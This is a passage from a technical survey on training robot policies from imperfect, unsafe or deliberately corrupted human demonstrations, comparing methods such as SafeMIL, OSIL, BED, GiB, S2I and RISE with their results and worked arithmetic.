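E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ b

E is the average over the policy's runs, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. If there are several hazards, each has its own cost and limit. The best safe policy earns the most reward without exceeding any limit. Because cost is separate from reward, a fast journey can't make up for a collision.

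For the microwave, each step in which the gripper pulls the door with more than 30 newtons could carry a penalty of 1, and every other step 0. Suppose the developer adds up the penalties in each recording without discounting and sets a limit of 3. A demonstration with two penalized steps passes and one with ten fails, whether or not the door opens.

The definition allows rare disasters because it limits only the average cost. A policy with a cost of 0 in 99 runs and 900 in the hundredth averages 9, which satisfies a limit of 10. Discounting also gives late accidents less weight. With γ = 0.99, a collision at the end of a 160-step run counts about a fifth as much as one at the start. Burnwal and colleagues therefore also report the average cost of the worst 20% of runs, which rare disasters raise more than they raise the overall average.

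### Rules written in advance

If a developer can write the cost down, she doesn't need to learn it. A program can check every step of every recording against limits like these (the numbers are only examples):

| Rule | What the check needs | A danger it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper slower than 25 cm per second | Gripper positions over time | A slow movement that traps a finger |
| Force below 30 newtons | A force sensor | A light push that tips a pan of soup |
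| At least 30 cm from any face | A reliable detector of people | A child hidden behind the oven door |
| Gripper stays out of a marked zone | A map of the kitchen | A hot pan that someone has moved |

At 20 states a second, the speed rule allows 1.25 centimetres between one state and the next. Such checks take little computation and identify exactly which step broke which rule. They also work when every contributor breaks the rule, unlike comparisons between contributors.

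Safety rules only cover dangers that someone anticipated and the equipment recorded. A rule about speed and force won't flag someone microwaving a bowl with a metal rim, and videos of chores contain no force readings. A demonstrator who swings a knife through a space that a child left a second earlier breaks no distance rule. Context also matters, since a blade close to a hand is normal when someone is slicing bread but alarming when they are passing the knife to someone.

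Burnwal and colleagues give surgical robots and offensive chatbot replies as cases where it is hard to specify how unsafe each step is. It is often easier to label a whole recording as unsafe. Accident reports and users' complaints supply such examples without anyone staging them.

### Subtracting the bad from the mixture

Suppose a developer has a few trips that she knows were dangerous and thousands that nobody has checked. SafeDICE, which Jang and colleagues published in 2023, was an early method for this situation. Burnwal and colleagues give its central formula, which amounts to a subtraction when written in terms of frequencies:

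safe frequency = (U − αN)/(1 − α)

SafeDICE estimates how often a state-action pair occurs in the safe part of an unchecked mixture as (U − αN)/(1 − α), where U is its frequency in the mixture, N is its frequency in the known bad set, and α is the share of the mixture that is bad. Suppose half the mixture is bad. Running a red light makes up 4% of the steps in the bad set and 2% of those in the mixture, so its safe frequency is (2% − 0.5 × 4%)/0.5 = 0. Stopping at a red light makes up none of the bad set and 1% of the mixture, so its safe frequency is 2%. SafeDICE then trains a policy by cloning, with more weight on behaviour typical of the safe part.

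The subtraction works only if every trip in the mixture is either safe or like those in the bad set, and a trip driven slightly too fast is neither.

*UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) takes a more direct approach by training the policy to behave as differently as possible from the bad demonstrations, whereas ordinary imitation trains it to match the demonstrations as closely as possible. It finds a reward that is low on the bad set and high elsewhere, then clones the unchecked recordings with more weight on actions that this reward favours.

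The table shows average return (total reward) and average cost on four simulated navigation tasks. Each task's mixture contained 400 safe and 1,600 unsafe recordings.

| Task | Cloning: return, cost | SafeDICE: return, cost | UNIQ: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 27.1, 48.8 | 27.0, 46.8 | 23.4, 27.1 |
| Car, reach goals | 34.1, 52.0 | 33.5, 50.5 | 27.9, 31.0 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 29.2, 118.7 | 28.8, 114.6 | 10.3, 19.1 |
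| Car, press buttons | 21.0, 191.4 | 21.4, 198.1 | 5.1, 65.8 |

SafeDICE barely improved on plain cloning. UNIQ greatly reduced safety violations, but on the button tasks it also lost most of the return. Hoang and colleagues explain that once the policy avoids the bad actions, it has no high-return actions left. A robot can avoid violations by never moving, so a low violation count means little unless the robot still does its job.

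Programs, not people, produced all of these demonstrations. Hoang and colleagues trained one program without safety constraints to produce the unsafe recordings and another with constraints to produce the safe ones. The mixture therefore has exactly the two-part structure that SafeDICE assumes, but people's recordings are unlikely to fall into two such distinct groups.

### From labelled groups to a cost for each step

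SafeMIL also starts with a small set of bad demonstrations and a large unchecked mixture, but it learns a cost for every state-action pair. The method is based on multiple-instance learning, in which labels apply to groups of examples and the algorithm must infer which examples account for a group's label.

SafeMIL fills one bag with K short clips from the bad set and another with K clips from the mixture. A neural network, ĉ, assigns each state-action pair a cost between 0 and 1. A bag's score is the average total cost of its clips:

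S = (1/K) Σ over clips Σₜ γᵗ ĉ(sₜ, aₜ)

Training adjusts the network so that the bad bag gets the higher score, by minimising

L = −log[exp(S_bad)/(exp(S_bad) + exp(S_mix))]

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and 0.31 when the bad bag's score is higher by 1.

To see how this produces costs for single steps, take driving clips of five steps and ignore discounting. In the bad set, 80% of steps are ordinary cruising and 20% are running a red light. Half the mixture is bad, so it has 80% cruising, 10% running a red light and 10% stopping at one. The average scores are

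S_bad = 5 × (0.8 × cruise + 0.2 × run)

S_mix = 5 × (0.8 × cruise + 0.1 × run + 0.1 × stop)

and the difference between them is 0.5 × (run − stop). The loss falls as this difference grows, so training pushes the cost of running a red light towards 1 and the cost of stopping towards 0, although nobody has labelled a single step.

The cost of cruising cancels out, so these averages don't determine it. The learned costs are therefore better for ranking recordings than for measuring how dangerous any one recording is. Anything else more common in the bad set will also be assigned a cost. If most of the accident reports come from rainy nights, the network may learn to treat rain as dangerous driving.

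### Why groups help

A clip from a dangerous trip may show only careful driving. Suppose one in ten clips from the bad set shows a violation, and one in twenty from the mixture does. If the method compared one clip from each, both or neither would show a violation 86% of the time. If it compared bags of 128 clips, the bag from the bad set would contain more violations about nine times in ten.

Burnwal and colleagues also calculate the chance that a bag of whole recordings from the mixture contains at least one safe one. If a share α of the mixture is safe, the chance is

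1 − (1 − α)^K

With α = 0.1, the chance that a mixed bag contains at least one safe recording is 57% for a bag of 8 and almost exactly 100% for a bag of 128. If all bad recordings have the same true cost, a single safe one lowers the average cost of the mixed bag. Real violations vary in severity, so the guarantee is weaker in practice. In the experiments, larger bags clearly helped on a swimming task, but on one navigation task bags of 1 and 8 did slightly better than larger ones.

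The developer can use the learned cost in two ways. She can set a threshold and keep only the recordings whose total cost C falls below it, or she can keep everything and weight each recording by

w = exp(−C/β)

With β = 0.5, the value used in the experiments, a recording with C = 0.5 has a weight of 0.37 and one with C = 3 has a weight of 0.0025, about 150 times smaller. Burnwal and colleagues also tried weighting each state-action pair by 1 − ĉ(s, a), which keeps the careful parts of a dangerous trip. This worked about as well as weighting whole recordings on the two tasks where they tested it.

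### What SafeMIL achieved

All six tasks come from DSRL, a public collection of simulated recordings for research on safe control. In three tasks, a simulated body must move fast without breaking a speed limit, and in the other three, a robot moves around hazards. SafeMIL used 50 bad recordings and a mixed set of 200. Burnwal and colleagues report no human demonstrators.

The table shows how much each policy's cost exceeded that of a reference policy trained with the true rewards and costs, so a negative figure means the policy was safer than the reference. In the last column, a return of 1 equals the reference policy's return. T-REX, an older method, learns a reward function that scores the mixture higher than the bad set.

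| Task | Cloning | SafeDICE | T-REX | SafeMIL | SafeMIL's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, speed limit | 14.7 | 6.9 | 9.3 | 1.2 | 0.99 |
| Swimmer, speed limit | 89.8 | 142.6 | 60.4 | 10.2 | 0.87 |
| Ant, speed limit | 38.5 | 41.0 | 25.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Circle a marked area | 83.4 | 65.4 | 4.8 | 39.2 | 0.94 |
| Reach goals | 10.3 | 11.1 | 11.0 | 5.6 | 1.46 |
| Press buttons | −10.7 | −11.1 | −15.1 | −10.3 | 0.95 |

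On the speed-limit tasks, SafeMIL came close to the reference policy's safety and kept most of the return. It did much worse than T-REX on the circling task and was no safer than plain cloning on the button task. Its average cost there was lower than the reference policy's, but the worst fifth of its runs had a cost 97 higher than the reference average.

Burnwal and colleagues report a median performance 3.7 times better than the best alternative, but that ratio depends on which value counts as zero. On the Ant task, T-REX's excess cost over the reference policy is 30 times SafeMIL's. If the reference policy's own cost were 20, the total costs would be about 46 for T-REX and 21 for SafeMIL.

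The choice of data also made the problem easier. The unsafe recordings came from the quarter with the highest costs and the safe ones from the quarter with the lowest, so the mixture contained no moderately unsafe behaviour, which would be common in a collection from thousands of households.

### Penalising future cost

The same researchers dealt with this in *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026). Their new mixture included every DSRL recording that earned more than half the maximum reward, whatever its safety cost.

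OSIL again learns a cost by comparing clips from the bad set with clips from the mixture. It also trains the network to represent steps from the same clip similarly, which lowered the final policy's cost on five of the six tasks. It then trains a second network, called a cost critic, to estimate Q(s, a), the total future cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The critic learns by making its estimates agree from one step to the next:

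Q(s, a) ≈ ĉ(s, a) + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

Here s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the policy's action there. This helps when an action causes harm only later, because the critic can propagate the penalty for a spilled bowl back to the bad grip that caused it.

The policy's loss adds the critic's estimate for starting states, s₀, to ordinary cloning:

L = −E[log π(a|s)] + λ E[Q(s₀, π(s₀))]

The weight λ changes during training. If the critic's estimated cost is 1 higher for the policy's actions than for the demonstrated ones, λ rises to 2.7 times its base value. If it is 1 lower, λ falls to 0.37 times its base value. OSIL therefore doesn't require anyone to choose which recordings to delete, although a developer could use the learned cost to rank them.

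The learned costs closely matched the recordings' true total costs on Walker, Ant and the circling task, but only partly on the other three tasks. The policies had lower costs than those of every alternative tested, including SafeDICE and T-REX-style methods. On average, their costs were lower than those of the best alternative by a factor of nearly 2.8. The experiments did not include SafeMIL, so it isn't clear whether this method is better than SafeMIL.

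Burnwal and colleagues also varied the set of bad recordings on the circling task. As they cut it from 50 recordings to 20, 10 and 5, the policy became less safe, because a smaller set covers fewer kinds of danger, but it remained safer than the alternatives. It also remained safer when 20% of the "bad" recordings were random ones from the mixture, though its safety got worse as that share rose to 50%.

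### Beginners fail as well as break rules

SafeMIL and OSIL both rely on the assumption that most recordings in the mixture show the task done well, though sometimes dangerously. Non-expert data may violate this assumption, because beginners who do something unsafe, such as knocking over a bowl, tend to fail at the task too.

Burnwal and colleagues tried something similar with OSIL on two navigation tasks. They filled the bad set with recordings that had high costs and low rewards, while the mixture contained recordings of every kind. Neither OSIL nor any of the alternatives learned a safe policy. There are many ways to do a task badly, such as standing still or driving in circles, and a small bad set can't include them all. The bad set also contained few examples of dangerous behaviour that succeeds at the task.

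A developer can avoid part of this problem by running a success checker first and looking for unsafe conduct only among the demonstrations that pass. She would still need known bad examples of each important kind of danger, since these methods can't be expected to recognise a danger unless the examples show it or something similar.

### Finding the odd ones out

In *Self Supervised Detection of Incorrect Human Demonstrations*, Sojib and Begum (2024) detected incorrect demonstrations without using known bad examples. They recruited 15 people with no experience of robots to control a real or simulated arm with a phone. Their dataset of 1,200 demonstrations covers three simulated tasks and two real ones (closing a drawer and moving a spoon into a cup).

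Their detector, BED, gives each demonstration i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and trains a policy at the same time. In its simplest form, it minimises

L = Σ wᵢ eᵢ + k(mN − Σ wᵢ)²

The policy's average squared error on demonstration i is eᵢ, N is the number of demonstrations, and m is the share of them that the developer believes to be correct. The second term, scaled by k, stops the method from setting every weight to zero. With ten demonstrations and m = 0.8, the optimal solution gives a weight of 0 to the two that the policy predicts worst. The full version also penalises demonstrations whose path or final state is unusual.

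For the tests, Sojib and Begum replaced 20% of a set of expert demonstrations with faulty ones. Some came from lay users who either struggled but finished the task or failed it. Others contained deliberate errors, mostly by an expert, such as picking up a spoon neatly and then throwing it on the table. The accompanying table shows how many faulty demonstrations BED accepted as correct.

| Task | Struggled but finished | Failed | Deliberate error |
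|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Move a can | 2 of 30 | 4 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Square nut | 3 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Close a drawer | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Spoon into cup | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

BED missed 8% of the struggles, 14% of the failures and 26% of the deliberate errors. Removing the failures it found raised the trained policy's success rate from 23% to 52% on the nut task, from 20% to 100% on the spoon task and from 0% to 100% on the drawer task.

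### Is an incorrect demonstration unsafe?

Sojib and Begum call policies that learn from faulty demonstrations "inaccurate and hence, unsafe". Hussein and Begum (2023) similarly warn in *Detecting Incorrect Visual Demonstrations for Improved Policy Learning* that an incorrect video can teach a robot to endanger people. Errors and dangers overlap, as in an example from Sojib and Begum in which a novice slams a refrigerator door while steering a robot.

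BED detects unusual behaviour, which can be safe. If nine out of ten drivers run a red light, BED would give a weight of 0 to the only safe recording. It would also flag a demonstrator who takes a long detour around a child, because few other recordings contain such a detour. The experiments measured the robot's success but not collisions or forces, so they can't show how many dangerous demonstrations BED would find.

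BED assumes that correct demonstrations outnumber faulty ones, and at most 40% were faulty in Sojib and Begum's tests. If most contributors share a habit, BED treats it as correct, as ILEED did with people who forced the oven's latch.

The same laboratory later made the method more selective. GiB, which Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), in *Good in Bad (GiB)*, describe, splits each demonstration into subtasks such as picking up a mug and putting it in a drawer. It takes the demonstrations that BED accepted and works out what is normal for each subtask, then removes the segments that are furthest from normal. It measures this with the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single feature is

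d = |x − μ|/σ

If the gripper is usually 10 centimetres above the drawer, with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, a gripper at 16 centimetres has a distance of 3. With many features, the formula also accounts for correlations between them.

On a real arm, a policy trained on the demonstrations GiB selected put a piece of toy broccoli in a drawer and closed it in 70% of 40 attempts. The success rate was 45% with BED's selection and 15% with the unfiltered data. Training on only the 40 good demonstrations also gave 15%, so differences in demonstration quality can't explain all of these results. GiB's lead over BED was smaller in four simulated tasks with errors by five lay users, averaging 73% against 71%.

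For the real-arm errors, two of the researchers acted out common mistakes, because letting lay users make them could have hurt someone. This was a sensible precaution, but it means the strongest result concerns errors the researchers already had in mind.

GiB also gives high distances to good actions that are rare. In one coffee-making demonstration, the distance peaked when the demonstrator nudged a fallen coffee pod upright. Deleting such a segment could remove a useful recovery. *From virtual demonstration to real-world manipulation using LSTM and MDN* (2016) reports that a robot learned to correct itself after training on failed grasps and bumps into shelves, along with people's attempts to correct them.

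### One unsafe demonstration in a hundred

In most of BED's tests, a fifth of the demonstrations were faulty. Dangerous behavior is probably much rarer in most datasets, which makes a detector's results harder to use.

Suppose a developer has 10,000 demonstrations, of which 1% are unsafe. Her detector flags 95% of the unsafe demonstrations (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the safe ones (its specificity).

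| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Safe | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 16% of the flagged demonstrations are unsafe. If 20% of the collection were unsafe, the same detector would flag 2,300 demonstrations, and 83% of them would be unsafe. The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but the first collection has far more safe demonstrations for each unsafe one, so a larger share of the flagged demonstrations are false alarms.

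The developer shouldn't withhold anyone's pay because of a flag that is wrong five times in six. She can have people review the 590 flagged recordings in about 20 hours, at two minutes each, compared with 333 hours for the whole collection. If she deletes all 590 without review, she loses 5% of her safe data. That loss matters more than the percentage suggests because the lost recordings are likely to be unusual ones, including careful detours.

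A second detector with the same accuracy would help if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. Deleting only the demonstrations that both flag would remove about 90 unsafe and 25 safe ones, leaving 10 unsafe ones. Reviewing every demonstration that either flags would leave less than one unsafe demonstration on average, but reviewers would watch about 965 safe ones. Two detectors trained on the same bad examples will tend to miss the same dangers, so the real benefit would be smaller.

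The five unsafe demonstrations that pass the single detector make up one in 1,882 of those that remain. They have very little weight in cloning overall, but may have a lot in particular situations. If they are the only recordings in which a child stands near the oven, the policy has nothing else to copy when a child is there.

The figure of five is also correct only if the detector works equally well on every kind of danger. Suppose 80 of the 100 unsafe demonstrations resemble the known bad examples and 20 are unsafe in new ways, which the detector flags no more often than safe behaviour. It catches 76 of the first kind and one of the second, and misses 23. Sensitivity measured on known bad examples would still be 95%.

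### Contributors who mean harm

A contributor who wants to corrupt a policy will try to look competent. They can pass the entry test, submit mostly good recordings and put the harmful behaviour in a few. BED's results with deliberate errors suggest why this is hard to detect. On the can task, it accepted 13 of 30 demonstrations in which an expert moved skilfully towards the wrong goal, but only 2 of 30 in which a lay user struggled but completed the task. The experts weren't trying to avoid detection, as a real attacker would.

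In *Robust Behavior Cloning with Adversarial Demonstration Detection*, Hussein, Crowe and colleagues propose a training method that detects and removes incorrect or potentially unsafe demonstrations. They call these demonstrations "adversarial", whatever the demonstrator's reasons. According to Sojib and colleagues' GiB paper, the method works only when the robot chooses from a fixed set of actions, which rules out most robot arms.

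Spot checks are simple but often miss rare sabotage. If one of a contributor's 50 recordings is harmful, a reviewer who watches five of them has a 10% chance of seeing it. If five are harmful, the chance of seeing at least one is 42%. Checking more of a new contributor's work helps, but an attacker can wait until the checks become less frequent.

A developer can also limit how much of the data comes from any one person. With a cap of 50 recordings in a collection of 10,000, nobody supplies more than 0.5%. Particular situations should have their own caps, because someone could stay under 50 and still make 11 of the only 20 recordings that show a child near the oven. Unless the developer verifies identities, one person can get around these caps by opening several accounts. A group of people working together can get around them even with verification.

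Statistics that resist extreme values, such as the median, offer some protection. If nine people move the gripper 2 millimetres and an attacker moves it 100, the average is 11.8 but the median is still 2. This comparison requires several people's actions in nearly the same state, which demonstrations rarely provide. An attacker who stays within the normal range also has little effect on the average or the median, but may still shift behaviour that depends on small distances.

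The set of known bad examples needs protection too. If it comes from users' reports, an attacker can report safe recordings as dangerous and teach the detector to reject careful behaviour. OSIL tolerated random mislabelling of a fifth of its bad set, but an attacker would choose the false reports that do the most damage. Someone the developer trusts should confirm each report before it enters the set.

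Written rules are harder to subvert because they don't depend on what other contributors do. A force limit rejects a violent pull even if a hundred accounts submit the same one. If the limit is also built into the robot's controller, it still applies when a harmful recording has passed every check.

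## Should poor demonstrations be discarded?

Developers do not want a robot to copy a recording in which the demonstrator exceeded a force limit. Most low-scoring recordings are harder to deal with, because the demonstrator fumbled, wandered or failed without endangering anyone. A developer can remove such a recording, give it less weight in training, keep only its good segments, or use it for something other than copying, such as learning the result of each movement.

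Discarding poor demonstrations is simple but can waste a lot of data. Kulkarni and colleagues cite the SayCan project, which recorded 276,000 attempts by robots and kept 12,000 of them, about 4%, after success filtering and human review.

### Removal and weighting

Weighted cloning gives each state-action pair a weight, wᵢ:

L(π) = −Σ wᵢ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary cloning. Setting a demonstration's weights to 0 removes it.

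Suppose three people demonstrate opening a microwave. In front of the handle, Ana and Bo each move the gripper forward 2 millimetres, but Cleo moves it 8. Her gripper slips under the handle, where nobody else's goes, and she backs it away 5 millimetres to try again. If the policy minimises squared error, its best output in each state is the weighted average of the actions recorded in that state.

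| Training data | In front of the handle | Under the handle |
|---|---|---|
| All three, equal weights | Forward 4 mm | Back 5 mm |
| Cleo removed | Forward 2 mm | No data |
| Cleo's weight cut to 0.25 | Forward 2.7 mm | Back 5 mm |

Removing Cleo's demonstrations gives the best approach to the handle, but leaves the robot with no example to copy if it slips underneath. Giving them a low weight instead makes the approach slightly worse but keeps the recovery, because hers is the only action demonstrated under the handle and so its weight cancels out. For the same reason, weighting would have preserved a bad response if Cleo had pushed upwards and bent the handle. In a real neural network, which shares its parameters between states, a low weight would also weaken the recovery somewhat.

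Where several people's actions overlap, the case for discarding poor demonstrations depends on whether their errors are random or consistent. Suppose there are 100 steady actions with a variance of 1 and 100 shaky ones with a variance of 4, all centred on the correct movement. The average of the steady actions has a variance of 0.01. Including the shaky ones at equal weight raises this to 0.0125, but including them at a quarter of the weight lowers it to 0.008. Discarding the shaky actions is therefore better than weighting them equally, but reducing their weight is better still. If the shaky people all overshoot, as Cleo did, any weight above zero pulls the policy towards their mistake, and collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't help.

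### Where the weights come from

Early methods relied on people to supply the weights. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues, 2019) uses confidence scores, which estimate the probability that a state-action pair came from good behaviour. Only a small part of the data needs these scores. The paper's first method, 2IWIL, trains a classifier to predict scores for the unlabelled pairs, then uses the scores as weights in GAIL, an imitation method that trains in a simulator. The second, IC-GAIL, mixes the policy's behaviour with examples of poor behaviour and trains the policy until the mixture resembles the whole dataset, so the policy has to produce the good behaviour.

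Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) objected in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations* that such scores have to come from an oracle, meaning someone who already knows which behaviour is good. They instead estimated the weights during GAIL training.

Sasaki and Yamashina (2021), in *Behavioral Cloning from Noisy Demonstrations*, used neither the scores nor the simulator. Their method trains a policy by cloning, then repeatedly trains a new one with each action weighted by the probability that the previous policy gave it. Suppose 60% of the actions in a state are correct and the other 40% share one mistake. The first policy gives the correct action a probability of 60%, and the next three rounds raise this to 69%, 77% and 84%, because each round multiplies the odds by 1.5. If the percentages were reversed, the method would strengthen the mistake. It therefore works only if good behaviour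 predominates, an assumption it shares with ILEED and BED.

*Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* criticises this assumption and takes the weights from a classifier trained to distinguish expert data from the rest. As *SynIL* (2026) points out, this requires somebody to pick out the expert data in advance.

Newer methods weight each action by its advantage, which is how much better it should turn out than the usual action in that state. *AWLS* (2026) tested this on simulated tasks for a robot hand. The researchers added slowly varying noise to the actions of expert programs that had succeeded nearly every time, until the programs succeeded less than 20% of the time. As the share of noisy recordings grew, every method got worse, but advantage weighting kept a higher success rate than cloning.

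Added noise may be a poor substitute for human error, though. Sojib, Ghattas and Begum (2025) note in *Curating Non-Expert Demonstrations for Safer Imitation Learning* that lay users' errors differ from added noise. A person who misunderstands a latch makes the same mistake every time, and giving poor demonstrations a small positive weight does harm when their errors repeat in this way.

### Keeping the good segments

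*Towards Effective Utilization of Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced S2I, a method that evaluates parts of a recording and then tries to repair the bad ones. It needs three expert demonstrations for reference.

1. Cut each recording wherever the gripper opens or closes, or the arm almost stops.
2. Draw the gripper's path onto the segment's first camera picture, and pair the result with the last picture.
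3. Train a neural network to recognise good segments. The good examples are the experts' segments drawn from different viewpoints. The bad examples are the same segments with noise added to the path or with the wrong final picture.
4. For each segment in the main dataset, find the 64 most similar examples and let them vote, with closer ones counting for more.
5. Keep the good segments as they are and repair the others.

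The repair starts by finding a shorter path through the recorded positions of a poor segment. From each position, the method moves to the nearest later position that lies within 75 degrees of the direction to the segment's end. If the gripper wandered left and came back, the path skips most of the detour. The states on the detour remain in the training data, but each gets a new action that leads towards the next position on the shorter path, so the data now includes examples of how to recover from a detour.

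Chen, Fang and colleagues tested S2I on small samples of robomimic's mixed-operator recordings, with 10 to 150 demonstrations per task. The table gives the average change in success for recurrent cloning, compared with training on the unaltered data.

| What S2I judges | Poor parts deleted | Poor parts repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Whole demonstrations | +0.8% | +14.2% |
| Segments | +1.8% | +17.1% |
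| Nothing (repairs everything) | – | −27.5% |

Most of the gain came from the repairs. Judging segments instead of whole demonstrations added only one to three points. Repairing everything made the results worse, probably because it also straightened good movements that were curved for a reason.

The experiment also included a simple filter that dropped every demonstration by robomimic's "worse" operators. With 50 demonstrations of the Square task, a diffusion policy had a success rate of 50.4% when trained on all of them, 36.8% after the filter and 58.0% after S2I. The filter removed nearly half of the data, presumably because the weakest operators' recordings are the longest. Fifty demonstrations are few to begin with, so filtering may do less harm on larger datasets.

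For tests on a real robot arm, the researchers mixed 25 expert and 25 poor demonstrations for each of three tasks. S2I raised a diffusion policy's success at taking a tissue from a box from 10% to 65%, over 20 trials. A stronger policy that used three-dimensional images already succeeded 90% of the time on that task and didn't improve, but its success at collecting three pens rose from 40% to 60%.

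The policy trained on repaired actions that no robot or person had carried out. A shorter path could pass through the oven door, or through the spot where a child stood when the demonstrator steered around her. A developer who uses such repairs should also check the new actions against her safety rules. Chen, Fang and colleagues acknowledge that S2I can also perform poorly on complex rotations.

### States that experts never reach

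The best argument for keeping clumsy demonstrations is that they show what to do after a mistake. If a skilled operator's gripper never slips under a handle, her recordings don't show how to recover when it does. This may partly explain why robomimic's recurrent policy did better when trained on recordings from all six operators than on those from the best two alone.

A clumsy recording that shows a recovery also shows the mistake that made it necessary, and a policy cloned from the recording learns both. The REAL-I Challenge, a 2026 competition in which teams trained two-armed humanoid robots on the same fixed data, gives examples of both discarding and keeping such recordings. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *How to Better Train VLAs* that the winning team, NUS-CLEAR, dropped the longest 5% and the shortest 5% of the roughly 100 recordings from the venue of the final. The long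 ones often contained hesitation, and the short ones were often incomplete. The team knew that some of the long ones contained recoveries but judged these too rare to make up for the errors around them.

The runner-up, RCL-Lab, scored 69.1 points without filtering any demonstrations, close to the winner's 71.0. The two teams started from different pretrained policies, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of filtering.

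Segment selection could separate a recovery from the mistake before it, but someone has to label the segments or train a reliable scorer, and NUS-CLEAR had no time for either. Another option is to learn from the consequences of the actions in poor recordings instead of copying them.

### Learning where actions lead

*Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Scalise et al., 2025) introduces RISE, a method that learns from non-expert data through offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to collect reward using only existing recordings. RISE needs no hand-written reward because it assigns 1 to every state-action pair in the expert recordings and 0 to every other pair.

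The method then estimates Q(s, a), the total reward that should follow from taking action a in state s:

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γV(s′)

Here r is the pair's reward, s′ is the next state, V(s′) is that state's value, and γ is 0.99. Suppose a state in the expert recordings has a value of 50. A beginner's action that leads there has a value of 0.99 × 50 = 49.5, even though its own reward is 0. The action before it has a value of about 49. An action that knocks the object into a corner has almost no value if no recording shows a recovery from there. A clumsy recording therefore shows which actions lead back to states in the expert recordings.

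A state's value should reflect the good actions available there, since the robot can avoid the bad ones. RISE therefore penalises its estimate of a state's value (V) nine times as heavily when it is below the estimated value of a recorded action (Q) as when it is above it.

The robot draws 64 candidate actions from a diffusion policy trained on all the recordings and carries out the one with the highest Q. All of this except the choice of rewards comes from an earlier method called IDQL.

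Huang and colleagues found that this often wasn't enough. Two recordings almost never pass through exactly the same state, so the diffusion policy tends to propose only what one person did at that point. If the beginner moved away from the handle, the 64 candidates may all move away, even if an expert moved towards it from a position a centimetre to the side. RISE widens the choice in two ways:

- It adds a penalty to the diffusion policy's training that prevents its output from changing sharply between similar states.
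- It copies actions between nearby states in different recordings. The distance between two states comes from an image-recognition network, so it reflects what the pictures show.

The researchers tested two kinds of non-expert data. In "play" data, a person moved the objects without trying to complete the task, starting from a much wider range of positions than the expert used. The other kind consisted of poor, partial or failed attempts. The table gives success rates for a policy cloned from expert data alone, one cloned from all the data, and three other methods. ILID, from *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (2024), adds only the non-expert actions that lead to expert states and imitates them using weighted behavior cloning.

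| Task | Expert + other recordings | Expert only | Everything | ILID | IDQL | RISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Play data** | | | | | | |
| Nut on peg | 200 + 224 | 18.7% | 0% | 35.3% | 19.6% | 50.7% |
| Nut on hook | 175 + 224 | 18.0% | 0% | 34.6% | 17.8% | 47.9% |
| Fit a block | 200 + 199 | 14.7% | 2.0% | 43.3% | 16.3% | 70.7% |
| Fit a tipped block | 200 + 303 | 0% | 0% | 9.3% | 8.0% | 51.3% |
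| Thread a needle | 200 + 200 | 17.3% | 0% | 20.3% | 9.8% | 22.7% |
| Lampshade (real arm) | 225 + 276 | 17.5% | 45.0% | 57.5% | 10.0% | 82.5% |
| Fold cloth (real arm) | 50 + 50 | 0% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 16.0% | 24.0% |
| **Poor or failed attempts** | | | | | | |
| Mug in drawer | 20 + 85 | 31.3% | 32.7% | 24.7% | 36.7% | 40.7% |
| Fit a tipped block | 10 + 100 | 20.0% | 23.3% | 22.7% | 35.7% | 36.0% |
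| Nut on peg | 20 + 80 | 8.0% | 34.0% | 32.0% | 41.3% | 56.0% |
| Table leg (real arm) | 50 + 150 | 25.0% | 0% | 30.0% | 0% | 50.0% |

RISE did best on every task. The real-arm figures each come from 25 to 40 runs, so the 24% for folding cloth is only six successes.

Plain cloning couldn't use most of the play data because it copies whatever people did, and these people weren't trying to finish the task. A policy trained on recordings of someone picking up a nut and wandering around with it will do the same. RISE treats such a movement as useful only if it brings the nut closer to a position from which an expert finished the job. The same play recordings worked for both the peg and the hook because they weren't aimed at a particular goal. With the lampshade, however, cloning everything helped, perhaps because random pushes sometimes moved the shade to where the expert's recordings began.

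In Huang and colleagues' results, cloning a mixture of good and poor attempts lowered success only on the table-leg task, although they write that it leads to a considerable drop. All 150 poor recordings for that task failed to insert the leg, and they outnumbered the good ones three to one. On the peg task, adding recordings from robomimic's inexperienced operators raised plain cloning's success rate from 8% to 34%. Clumsy attempts at the right goal can therefore be worth copying when expert recordings are scarce.

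A robot's own failures can also be used as non-expert data. On the lampshade task, the researchers ran a weak policy, sorted its runs into successes and failures, and retrained RISE on the enlarged dataset. The success rate rose from 20% to 55%, and to 60% after another round.

RISE is weaker where a task needs precision. Borrowing an action from a nearby state helps in open space but not at the eye of a needle, and RISE gained little on that task. Huang and colleagues say a developer has to know which parts of a task need precision, and they tuned the borrowing distance separately for each task. RISE also requires recordings already identified as expert. It needs separate safety limits because a rough shove and a gentle push both have a reward of 0, and it will select whichever leads back to the expert's states sooner.

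*Robust Offline Imitation Learning from Diverse Auxiliary Data* (2024) applies behavior cloning to the state-action pairs that a learned reward function scores highly and reinforcement learning to the rest. Sagheb and Losey, in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, let the robot consider actions near the one a person showed, since someone who overshoots the goal has still indicated roughly where it is.

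### Broad data first, selected data last

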